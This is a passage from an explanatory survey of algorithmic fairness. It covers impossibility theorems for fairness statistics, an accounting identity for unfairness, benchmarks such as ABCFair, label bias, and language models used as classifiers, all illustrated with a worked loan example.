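The second conflict is the one behind the COMPAS dispute. In any group, true positives make up a share π·TPR of the members and false positives a share (1 − π)·FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in a study of reoffending scores:

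FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher false positive rate.

In the loan example, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. The rates are equal only because the difference in precision offsets the difference in base rates. To raise precision in B to 80%, as in A, while keeping B's true positive rate at 80%, the bank has to cut B's false positive rate to 5% by approving 4 unqualified applicants instead of 16. Keeping the false positive rate at 20% with a precision of 80% would require a true positive rate of 320%, which is impossible.

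The same arithmetic accounts for much of ProPublica's finding. In its data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a score with 60% precision and a 60% true positive rate for both groups would have false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was about 21 points.

For yes-or-no decisions, a model with no false positives escapes this conflict even if it misses some qualified applicants, as Smola and Smola note. Writers often overlook this exception and say that only a perfect model escapes. Suppose the bank approves 25 of A's 50 qualified applicants, 10 of B's 20, and nobody else. Precision is 100%, TPR is 50% and FPR is 0 in both groups, even though the bank has turned away 35 qualified applicants.

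### The conflict for scores

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for soft scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, a fraction *s* of the people given score *s* are positive. The second is that the average score of truly positive people is the same in every group, and the third is the same requirement for truly negative people. If base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can satisfy all three.

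The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate π. Let *m*₁ be the average score of positive people and *m*₀ the average score of negative people, both the same in every group. Then, for each group,

π = π·*m*₁ + (1 − π)·*m*₀ = *m*₀ + π(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's shows that the gap in base rates equals that same gap times (*m*₁ − *m*₀). If the gap isn't zero, *m*₁ − *m*₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person must score 1 and every negative person 0.

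The conflict appears in the loan example when each applicant's score is the share of qualified people among applicants from the same group who received the same decision. Approved applicants score 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and rejected applicants score 0.2 in A and 0.059 in B. These scores are calibrated within each group, but qualified applicants average 0.68 in A and 0.41 in B, and unqualified applicants average 0.32 in A and 0.15 in B.

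However, decisions based on a calibrated score can still have equal error rates. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.3, it makes the same decisions as before, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar with working out when this combination is possible. The conflict with equal precision remains, because precision is still 80% in A and 50% in B.

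### Which statistics can be combined

Most of this research concerns impossible combinations, but Defrance and De Bie asked which combinations of seven common statistics a model can equalise across two groups. They count a combination as possible if it can hold for a range of unequal base rates without fixing any cell of the confusion matrices at a particular value.

By this definition, every pair is possible. For example, the bank can equalise both selection rates and true positive rates by leaving group A's decisions alone and approving 34 unqualified applicants in group B instead of 16. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 80%, but B's false positive rate rises to 42.5% and its precision falls to 32%.

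Only five of the 35 possible triples can hold together, and no set of four can. The middle column below gives the condition each triple imposes when base rates differ, apart from special cases such as models that make no errors of one kind.

| Equal statistics | Further condition | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR | TPR = FPR | No better than a lottery |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | TPR = 1 − FPR | The loan model is an example |
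| TPR, precision, false negatives per false positive | None | The first two imply the third |
| FPR, false omission rate, false negatives per false positive | None | The first two imply the third |
| Precision, false omission rate, accuracy | Precision = 1 − false omission rate | Yes and no decisions are right equally often |

Defrance and De Bie call a possible combination maximal if adding any other statistic would make it impossible. The twelve maximal combinations are the five triples and the seven pairs that are not part of any of those triples. Four of the pairs consist of the selection rate and either precision, the false omission rate, accuracy, or the ratio of false negatives to false positives. The other three are TPR with the false omission rate, FPR with precision, and accuracy with the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

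The first triple is technically possible, but it is useless to anyone who wants the model to predict anything. A user who chooses demographic parity can therefore usefully add only one more of these statistics.

Textbooks state that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict. This does not contradict the list, because those three conditions are stronger than the ones listed. Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. Separation requires the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same chance of being positive, whichever group they belong to.

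For yes-or-no decisions, independence means equal selection rates, separation means equal TPR and equal FPR, and sufficiency means equal precision and equal false omission rates. Any two of these criteria therefore involve at least three statistics, and separation and sufficiency together involve four. Independence and separation together equalise the first triple in the table. Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ, because two groups with the same distribution of scores, and the same rate of positive outcomes at each score, must have equal base rates. A user who equalises only TPR and precision meets half of separation and half of sufficiency, and no theorem rules out that combination.

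### How unfairness moves from one statistic to another

The impossibility theorems say which gaps can't all be zero, but not how large they must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an exact answer for two groups and a score that is globally calibrated. This means that among all the people given score *s*, a fraction *s* are positive, though the fraction may differ between groups. For such a score,

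imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × gap in group share.

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same true label. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, in which a label or score counts for more if many people have it and both groups are well represented among them. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the true label (1 or 0). The gap in group share is group A's share of the people with positive labels minus its share of those with negative labels. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

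This applies to the loan model once its decisions are turned into scores without using group membership. Of the 82 approved applicants, 56 are qualified, so each scores 0.683. Of the 118 rejected applicants, 14 are qualified, so each scores 0.119. The mean squared error is 0.1505. Group A makes up 50 of the 70 qualified applicants and 50 of the 130 unqualified ones, so the gap in group share is 0.714 − 0.385, or 0.3297. The budget is 0.1505 × 0.3297 = 0.0496.

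The model has equal error rates, so the imbalance is zero and the whole budget must be miscalibration. The 30-point gap in precision has a weight of 0.0976 and contributes 0.0293. The 14.1-point gap in false omission rates has a weight of 0.1441 and contributes 0.0203. The two contributions sum to 0.0496.

The group-specific scores from the previous example are calibrated within each group, so their miscalibration is zero and all the unfairness is imbalance. Total unfairness is slightly smaller, at 0.0458, because these scores use group membership and are more accurate.

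Under the identity, a more accurate score reduces total unfairness in this setting, while a change that leaves the mean squared error the same can only shift unfairness between the two kinds. But the terms have signs, so a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other, and a small total could hide two large gaps. The identity is also no reason to prefer one kind of unfairness to the other.

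The conflict can disappear when the model predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. In one of Elzayn and Goldin's examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model knows only whether a person's outcome is above or below 0.5. It predicts 0.75 for people in the upper half and 0.25 for people in the lower half. Group membership depends only on which half a person is in, and one group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower. The predictions are calibrated within both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction whatever their group. This holds even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are far from perfect.

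### What mitigation methods do to the other statistics

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a dataset of bank marketing calls. They trained four kinds of classifier with increasing numbers of features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness decreased in line with the identity. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that it remains a good approximation in samples of ordinary size.

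Elzayn and Goldin's second experiment is more informative. They applied methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, which between them cover pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which increased the total. As Elzayn and Goldin gradually strengthened a penalty for imbalance in logistic regression, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total rose.

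A narrower penalty, applied only to imbalance among people in the positive class, had less predictable effects. On some datasets it also reduced imbalance among people in the negative class, but on COMPAS it reversed the direction of that imbalance.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured such side effects on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They trained models whose internal features had nearly the same distribution in both groups, which pushes selection rates closer together. Before training, they removed half the positive cases from one group to widen the differences in base rates and make the conflict easier to see. The table shows the gaps between groups, in percentage points, first for an ordinary model and then for one with matched feature distributions.

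| Task | Selection rate | Equalized odds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 → 4 | 28 → 40 | 18 → 49 |
| Dutch census | 30 → 1 | 5 → 31 | 27 → 63 |
| Communities and Crime | 43 → 5 | 20 → 28 | 50 → 71 |
| Taiwan credit | 7 → 1 | 8 → 14 | 19 → 28 |
| COMPAS | 21 → 2 | 15 → 11 | 23 → 33 |
| X-ray, edema | 15 → 1 | 10 → 5 | 8 → 16 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 13 → 1 | 9 → 5 | 9 → 17 |

The precision gap widened on all seven tasks. The equalized-odds gap widened on four but shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the theorems, under which the two gaps can't both be zero but can both shrink if the original model's gaps were larger than necessary. The minimum gaps are also smaller for a model that predicts less well, and on COMPAS the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64. On the X-ray tasks it fell by only 0.01, so the equalized-odds gap shrank there with little loss in predictive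 performance.

When Parikh and colleagues instead aligned the features separately among positive and negative cases, the equalized odds gap fell on six of the seven tasks, but the precision gap still grew on six. AUROC fell by at most 0.03.

### Coming close on several statistics

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorems matter less in practice because users rarely need exact equality. They first considered a user who wants false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy to differ by at most γ between two groups whose base rates differ by ε. If ε is at least 2γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that allow this is

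4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

With a tolerance of 5 points and the base rates of the loan example, the share is 56%. This share includes many combinations that no bank would want, such as those of models that are wrong most of the time.

Precision doesn't lead to such a simple formula, so Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the solutions on a grid. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many solutions whenever base rates differed by less than 20 points. Solutions were more common when base rates were near 50% and when precision was high. The accounting identity helps explain the effect of precision, because more accurate predictions leave less unfairness to distribute.

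They then looked for solutions in real data, using 16 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute. For each, they asked whether one could select a given share of people so that the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision were all close enough across groups. They capped precision at 70% to imitate an imperfect model. In eight cases this was possible for every share they tried, in six only for some shares, and in two for none. One of the two failures was a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, so a small difference in base rates doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

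The search used the true labels to decide whom to select, so it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information available at decision time. Jiang and Dobriban's experiment, described earlier, is a better guide to the loss of accuracy, because they narrowed several gaps at once with a real model and its accuracy fell as a result.

A very cautious bank can also meet all three at once, because tolerances in percentage points are lenient when rates are low. Suppose it approves 15 qualified and 3 unqualified applicants in group A, and 6 qualified and 1 unqualified in group B. The true positive rate is 30% in both groups, precision is 83% in A and 86% in B, and the false positive rates are 6% and 1.25%. All three gaps are below 5 points, yet an unqualified applicant in A is almost five times as likely to get a loan as one in B.

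### When base rates change

All these results assume fixed base rates, but base rates can change after a model goes into use. Suppose group B's base rate in the loan example rises from 20% to 40%, and the model still approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Equalized odds still holds, but B's selection rate rises from 32% to 44% and its precision from 50% to 73%, both closer to group A's.

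A model that starts with parity can lose it when the groups' base rates change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data from which they had removed three-quarters of one group's positive cases. In the models trained for equal selection rates, the gap in those rates grew from 2 points to 19. In the models trained for equalized odds, the gap in equalized odds stayed small, at 5 points before and 3 after, but the gap in selection rates grew from 1 point to 32.

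People may also change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, for example by repaying more reliably if that makes future loans easier to get. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that a decision maker can then design a rule with equal error rates and equal precision, even when the groups face different costs and the available information about them differs. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so the groups' base rates must be equal once people have responded to the rule, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. A benchmark with a fixed test set can't show whether a rule would have this effect, because the test labels don't change in response to the model's decisions.

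## Benchmarks that let the user choose the statistic

Because the statistics conflict, a mitigation method that does best on one may do badly on another. A single ranking of methods therefore helps only users who want the statistic the benchmark measured. Defrance and colleagues designed ABCFair to let users choose how methods are compared.

### Why one ranking misleads

ABCFair accounts for four differences between applications. One is the stage at which a method acts, which affects who can use it and what it can guarantee. For example, an organisation that publishes a debiased dataset can't promise that models trained on it will be fair, because whoever trains them may introduce new bias.

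Methods also differ in how many groups they can handle. Many accept only two, so a user who cares about combinations such as Black women learns little from a ranking based on men and women.

The fairness notion matters because a method designed to equalize the user's chosen statistic has an advantage over one designed for something else. It isn't always obvious what a method is designed to equalize. Some methods meant to achieve demographic parity change only the training data or the model's internal features, which doesn't guarantee equal selection rates in the final output.

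Finally, some methods produce soft scores and others produce hard decisions, and a method built for one may look poor when a benchmark evaluates it on the other.

### How ABCFair works

The software has three components. Dataset loads the data, arranges the sensitive attributes as binary, intersectional or parallel groups, and controls whether the model receives those attributes as input. FairnessMethod can change the data, the training or the outputs, and changes nothing for the unmitigated baseline. Evaluator calculates performance and fairness violations for every group format and both output types. All methods use the same neural network for a given dataset, and Defrance and colleagues tuned its settings without any mitigation.

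They tested ten methods.

| Method | Stage | What it does | Statistics it can target | Output it is built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | Pre-processing | Weakens the link between features and sensitive attributes | Selection rate | Not applicable |
| Label Flipping | Pre-processing | Changes some training labels | None directly | Not applicable |
| Prevalence Sampling | Pre-processing | Samples some groups more or less often | None directly | Not applicable |
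| Learning Fair Representations | Pre-processing | Re-encodes the features to hide the sensitive attribute | Selection rate | Soft |
| Fairret Norm | In-processing | Penalises the size of the violations | All seven | Soft |
| Fairret projection | In-processing | Penalises the distance to the nearest fair scores | All seven | Soft |
| LAFTR | In-processing | Trains against a second network that guesses the sensitive attribute | True and false positive rates together, accuracy | Soft |
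| Prejudice Remover | In-processing | Penalises dependence between output and sensitive attribute | Selection rate | Soft |
| Exponentiated Gradient | In-processing | Solves a series of reweighted classification problems | Selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy | Hard |
| Error Parity | Post-processing | Sets a separate threshold for each group | Selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, or the last two together | Hard |

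The seven statistics are the selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, false omission rate, accuracy and F1 score. Only the two fairret methods can target precision, the false omission rate or the F1 score.

Five of the six datasets come from US census data, with tasks such as predicting employment or a commute of more than 20 minutes. The sixth, SchoolPerformance, has two sets of labels and so counts as two datasets in the results. Defrance and colleagues ran everything with five random seeds. The results could fill 98 tables, one for each combination of dataset, statistic and output type. Defrance and colleagues print three of these and leave users to generate the rest.

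Each method has a setting for how strongly it enforces fairness, and the team tried several values. For a given limit *k* on the violation, a table shows the method's best performance among the settings whose violation is below *k*. Suppose three settings give violations of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, with AUROCs of 81%, 80% and 76%. The method then scores 80% under a limit of 0.35 and 76% under a limit of 0.20. If the user doesn't specify limits, the software uses a quarter, a half and the whole of the unmitigated model's violation (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, *Supplementary material*, 2024).

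A dash in the table means that none of the settings tried met the fairness limit, though another setting might. For the printed tables, the team tried between 7 and 11 settings per method, and added some by hand to fill gaps.

The supplement also contains two wrong formulas. Its "false positive rate" divides the number of people the model rejects by the number who are unqualified, which would give 100% for group A in the loan example instead of 20%. Its F1 score has a minus sign instead of a plus, which leads to division by zero for group A. The experiments used the fairret library to measure fairness, so the errors may be only in the write-up.

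### Results on public health coverage

The printed tables are for ACSPublicCoverage, where the model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. The results below are for demographic parity with binary groups and cover the limits that each method met.

| Method | AUROC on soft scores | Accuracy on hard decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Fairret projection | 81.2% | 78.5–78.8% |
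| Error Parity | About 70% | 78.8–78.9% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 70.5–71.1% | 49.6–72.3% |

Error Parity is among the best methods when judged on decisions but among the worst when judged on scores. This is mostly because its thresholds discard the ranking among people who get the same decision. That loss doesn't matter to a user who needs only decisions, but it lowers the AUROC. A positive and a negative person who get the same decision are tied, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so it equals the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The loan model's decisions, for example, would have an AUROC of 80% whatever the underlying scores were.

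Output type doesn't fully explain the results. Exponentiated Gradient is also built for hard decisions, but its accuracy never exceeded 72.3% and was no better than random guessing under the strictest limit.

With parallel groups, these were the only two methods to bring the violation on hard decisions below 0.30. Error Parity had an accuracy of 78.3% under that limit and 77.5% under a limit of 0.10. The fairret projection method had met every limit on soft scores without losing performance, but it met neither limit on hard decisions, because equal average scores did not produce equal decisions once a threshold was applied.

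Pre-processing methods rarely reached low violations. In the test of equal opportunity on soft scores with parallel groups, the unmitigated violation was 0.22, and Data Repairer, Label Flipping and Prevalence Sampling didn't bring it below even 0.20. Learning Fair Representations did, but its AUROC was only 63%. With binary groups, Label Flipping met all three limits without lowering AUROC, but the unmitigated violation there was only 0.021.

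In-processing methods sometimes improved a statistic they didn't target. Prejudice Remover, which targets selection rates, also met limits on equal opportunity with parallel groups, at an AUROC of 79.2%. Defrance and colleagues suggest that such methods act on bias at a deeper level. The evidence for this is limited, because the paper prints results for only two statistics on one dataset. The theorems on incompatible statistics also imply that improving one statistic won't always improve another.

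One of the published baselines must be wrong. For hard decisions, the paper gives the unmitigated model a demographic parity violation of 0.31 with intersectional groups and 0.50 with parallel ones, but the intersectional violation can never be the smaller of the two. The rest of the table fits poorly with the apparent explanation, that the two numbers were swapped. Most methods change the model very little at their weakest setting, so if the intersectional violation had started at 0.50, nearly all of them should have met a limit of 0.75, but seven of the ten did not.

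The figure 0.31 is more likely a copying error, because the paper's table for equal opportunity gives the same number for the intersectional violation. In most of the printed comparisons, the loosest limit is close to the unmitigated violation. Here the loosest limits are 1.00 for intersectional groups and 0.50 for parallel ones, so the parallel figure is probably right and the true intersectional violation is probably near 1.

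### When the labels are biased

All these comparisons treat the labels as correct. SchoolPerformance lets researchers test what happens when labels are wrong. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders built it from existing school records of 856 pupils. They showed people some facts about each pupil and asked them to guess whether the pupil would succeed. Each pupil therefore has two labels, one based on a person's guess and one based on the actual result.

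Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, as a school might train one on teachers' past judgments, and evaluated them on both the guesses and the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the actual results. Methods that did better when evaluated on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

Suppose, for example, that two groups have 100 pupils each, and 60 in each group would pass. The guessers get group A exactly right, but in group B they wrongly expect 20 of the 60 to fail. A model that copies the guesses selects 60% of A and 40% of B, and is 100% accurate against the guesses and 90% accurate against the results. If a mitigation method raises B's selection rate to 60% by adding the 20 underrated pupils, accuracy falls to 90% against the guesses and rises to 100% against the results.

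The gain depends on adding the right pupils. If the method picked 20 at random from the 60 in B whom the guessers rejected, only about 7 would pass, and accuracy on the results would fall to about 87%. Correcting a bias in the labels can therefore improve both fairness and accuracy, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The same example shows why biased labels are a particular problem for statistics that use them. The copying model has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups when measured against the guesses, so it satisfies equal opportunity. When measured against the results, its rate is 100% in A and 67% in B. Biased labels can similarly distort the false positive rate, precision, the false omission rate and accuracy. The selection rate doesn't use labels, so it shows the 20-point gap in both cases.

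The SchoolPerformance experiment is small, so its test sets are too. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results probably also contain some bias. Few datasets have two sets of labels, because it is often impossible to observe what would have happened without a biased decision.

In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues found a way around this for hiring. They used an audit study by Neumark, Burn and Button. In an audit study, researchers send employers invented résumés that are comparable except for a trait such as age. Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Since the résumés were otherwise comparable, unbiased employers would have called back equal shares.

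Sariola and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks to predict the callbacks, then selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. To correct the labels, they estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. They changed "callback" to "no callback" for the younger applicants whom age seemed to have helped most, and "no callback" to "callback" for the older applicants whom it seemed to have hurt most, until both groups had equal callback rates.

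A common mitigation method resamples the training data so that both groups have the same base rate. This method appeared to achieve parity when evaluated against the original labels, but had a disparity of about 10 percentage points when evaluated against the corrected labels. Training on corrected labels reduced measures of disparity by up to 60% compared with resampling.

Their main measure was the gap in false positive rates, and they give an example of how biased labels distort it. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants have negative labels, and a classifier wrongly selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 points. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 of the older ones with negative labels missed out because of theirs. Correcting these labels leaves 120 younger and 80 older applicants with negative labels.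 If the classifier selected 15 of each 20, false positives rise to 45 among the young and fall to 5 among the old. The rates become 37.5% and 6.25%, a gap of 31 points.

The experiment determines how many labels to change, but a statistical model selects which ones, so the 10-point disparity depends partly on how accurate that selection is. Ordinary hiring data would be harder to correct because real applicants differ in more than age. When Sariola and colleagues reintroduced this kind of imbalance, the standard measure could even get the direction wrong, making a classifier that discriminated against older applicants appear to discriminate against younger ones.

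A tool can also appear fair because it doesn't work. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) makes this point about AI résumé screening, where an apparent lack of bias may only mean that the tool can't judge résumés. A tool that rated résumés at random would, on average, have the same selection and error rates in every group. A violation is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance.

### Other benchmarks

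Two earlier benchmarks appear to name different overall winners. For *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments with in-processing methods on tables, photographs and text. They wanted a common procedure because earlier papers had prepared the same datasets differently. Reported accuracy on the Adult dataset, for example, differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers.

HSIC, which penalises a general measure of statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, was the best overall method in their tests. It did especially well on tabular data but less well on photographs. Adversarial debiasing, which like LAFTR trains the model against a second network, gave erratic results that users couldn't control by changing the strength of the debiasing. On tabular data and photographs, fairness measures fluctuated more than performance during training,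 so two equally accurate runs may differ in fairness depending on when training stops.

Han and colleagues also checked whether popular datasets contain enough disparity to be worth using. They advise against three of ABCFair's five census tasks, including ACSPublicCoverage, the one used in its printed tables. With an ordinary model, the gap in selection rates between men and women on ACSPublicCoverage was only 2 percentage points. But they considered only two groups at a time, and ABCFair found an intersectional violation of 0.48 on the same task.

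Han and colleagues also rejected ACSEmployment, where selection rates for men and women differed by 0.6 points but their measure of equalized odds showed a gap of 10.8. The dataset could be a good test of equalized odds, even though it is a poor test of demographic parity. They note that the right measure depends on the application.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods on equalized odds, using about 11,000 models and six tabular datasets. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers had required exact equality from it while allowing other methods some disparity, and had often applied it to a weaker starting model.

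Their remedy for the second problem, called unprocessing, removes the fairness adjustment from a model. Suppose a mitigated model has 78% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, while an ordinary model has 80% accuracy and a gap of 20. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing keeps the mitigated model's scores but gives each group the threshold that maximises accuracy. If accuracy rises only to 79%, the mitigated model's scores are probably less informative than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model, with thresholds set for a 5-point gap, should then match or beat the mitigated model's original 78% accuracy.

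On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and gave it separate thresholds for each group. At every level of disparity, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Other methods can still be useful, since on three of the five main datasets the best starting model had been trained with a fairness method, possibly because such methods use more computing power and produce better scores.

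ABCFair is consistent with this result, because Cruz and Hardt's own software, Error Parity, did very well on the hard decisions for which they designed it. Their finding doesn't extend to users who need scores. They also didn't test photographs or text, where the starting model may be further from the best possible one.

### Separate thresholds in practice

A later study shows how separate thresholds can fail even on tabular data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) applies Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool, in eight evaluations from fields including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two of the eight use the same law school data.

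The tool reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. The paper therefore recommends measuring the disparity before trying to reduce it. But only four cases started below 5 points, and all three increases were small, the largest from 0.9 points to 3.1. Gaps that happen to be tiny in one measurement also tend to be larger in the next, even if the tool has no effect.

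Each of the five failures among the large gaps has a specific explanation. Four involved very small groups. For example, the COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compared the highest and lowest rates across all groups. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in all four cases.

The fifth was a random forest that predicted students' results. It fit its training data perfectly, and the tool chose thresholds on that same data, so the thresholds didn't suit new students and the gap grew from 24 points to 36. Choosing the thresholds on separate data reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

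The tool can also bring groups closer to parity in an undesirable way. In the consumer lending evaluation, one model originally predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers in each income quartile, and 2.8 times as often for the lowest quartile as for the highest. After the tool was applied, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, although only 20% actually defaulted. The fairness constraint isn't solely responsible for the increase, because the tool also optimized for a different measure of accuracy from the original model's, one that gives equal weight to defaulters and non-defaulters.

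### Finding a method that fits

A user who has chosen a statistic still has to find out which methods can target it. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, looked for this information in the online documentation of 20 methods from popular software packages. For 3 methods, they couldn't find which statistic or notion of fairness the method targets. For 13, the documentation didn't make clear whether the method handles more than two groups.

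They propose a standard information sheet with six parts: general details such as the version and licence, how the method works, where it acts and on which models, what kind of fairness it is meant to achieve, what software it needs, and what data its developers have tested it on. They wrote 24 sheets and put them on a searchable website. For example, a user who needs equal precision across several groups could use the sheets to rule out unsuitable methods before running a benchmark. The sheets don't measure performance, and the researchers argue that no general leaderboard of these methods can exist because what counts as bias depends heavily on the setting.

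### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also act as a classifier. The user describes a person in words, for example "age is 38, occupation is sales", and asks the model to predict the label. The model's answer is a hard decision about a person with a known group and true label, so all the statistics in ABCFair apply unchanged.

In their April 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues tested eight mitigation methods for language models and eight conventional ones. Most of the language-model methods put 16 labelled examples in the prompt. They try to reduce bias by choosing which examples to include, such as half from each group, or by changing the labels. Averaged over six tasks, the conventional methods left gaps between groups that were about 48% smaller in selection rate and about 60% smaller in true positive rate. Their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms.

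The averages combine tasks with very different results. For predicting reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute, the average gap in true positive rates was 49 points for the language-model methods and 9 for the conventional ones. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, the best language-model method had smaller gaps than the conventional average, though it was slightly less accurate.

The language models had seen only 16 examples, while the conventional methods learned from the whole training set. To test whether this explained the language models' poor results, Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on all the training data. This improved them considerably, but they were still not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison, and they predicted significantly better in only 37.5% of comparisons. Li and colleagues also tried four stronger models, including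 GPT-5, with examples in the prompt. Conventional methods still did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons, all of them on Adult. The ranking may change with the newer models that have since appeared, but the result is a reason to include conventional methods in any test.

### Text that a model writes

The approach also works when the input is text, as long as the output is still a decision. Han and colleagues tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not, and compared comments by the gender or race they mention. They found trade-offs similar to those in tabular data.

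Letting the user choose the statistic works less well when the output is text, such as a job reference or medical advice. To calculate a selection rate, the user first has to turn each text into a number, perhaps by using a second model to classify each reference as favourable or unfavourable. True positive rates and precision also require knowing which people deserved a favourable reference, and there is usually no true label for that.

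The judging model's errors then become part of the result. Suppose a language model writes 100 references for each of two groups, and 20 in each group are lukewarm. If the judging model recognises 90% of the lukewarm references in one group and 70% in the other, and makes no other mistakes, it will count 18 and 14. The user would see a gap of 4 percentage points where none exists. The benchmark's designers would need to have people check a sample of the judgments in each group before relying on it.

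The possible stages of mitigation also change. According to surveys that *BiMi Sheets* cites, methods for language models may alter the prompt, edit the trained model, change how it picks each word, or rewrite the finished text. A benchmark for generated text could keep ABCFair's rule of reporting the best performance under a chosen limit. But its designers would have to redefine both performance and the statistic for each use, because a good job reference and good medical advice share little that a single number could measure.

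## Causal fairness compared with output statistics

Fairness benchmarks usually evaluate a model using its outputs, the true labels and each person's group. This data can show that a statistic differs between groups, but not why. As Ferrara points out, standard measures therefore can't separate unjustified bias from differences that legitimate features explain. Causal fairness is a family of definitions based on whether the sensitive attribute influences the output, and by which routes.

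### Two scenarios that no output statistic can tell apart

Hardt and colleagues proved that this limit applies to their own criteria and to every other oblivious criterion. They constructed two scenarios that can both describe a lender. Let G be a person's group, +1 or −1, with half the population in each. Let Y be +1 for people who would repay a loan and −1 for people who wouldn't.

In Scenario I, the groups repay at different rates. The probability that Y = *y* in group *g* is 1/(1 + e^(−2*gy*)), so 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 would repay. The lender sees each applicant's financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. X₂ is related to the group only through Y. The most accurate score is R = X₂ + G, which is raised or lowered because of the applicant's group.

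In Scenario II, the groups have different incomes, and the chance of repaying depends only on income, X₃. The probability that Y = *y* at income *x* is 1/(1 + e^(−2*xy*)). Incomes in group *g* are a mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. One is centred at *g* + 1 with weight 1/(1 + e^(−2*g*)), and the other is centred at *g* − 1 with the remaining weight. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which doesn't use the group.

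The joint distribution of group, score and label is the same in both scenarios. Each group is half the population. Within group +1, the Scenario I score is centred at 2 for the 88% who repay and at 0 for the 12% who don't, which is exactly the mixture of incomes in Scenario II. The score and income distributions also match within group −1. In Scenario I, knowing the group multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(2G), and knowing financial activity multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The odds are therefore e^(2R), as in Scenario II, so the group adds no information about repayment once we know the score R.

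Suppose two applicants, one from each group, score 1.5 and −0.5 and have a 95% and a 27% chance of repaying, respectively. In Scenario I, they have the same financial activity, 0.5, but the lender scored them differently because of their group. In Scenario II, they have different incomes.

If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, the true positive rates are 98% and 50% in both scenarios, so equal opportunity fails. Sufficiency holds in both, because people with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group.

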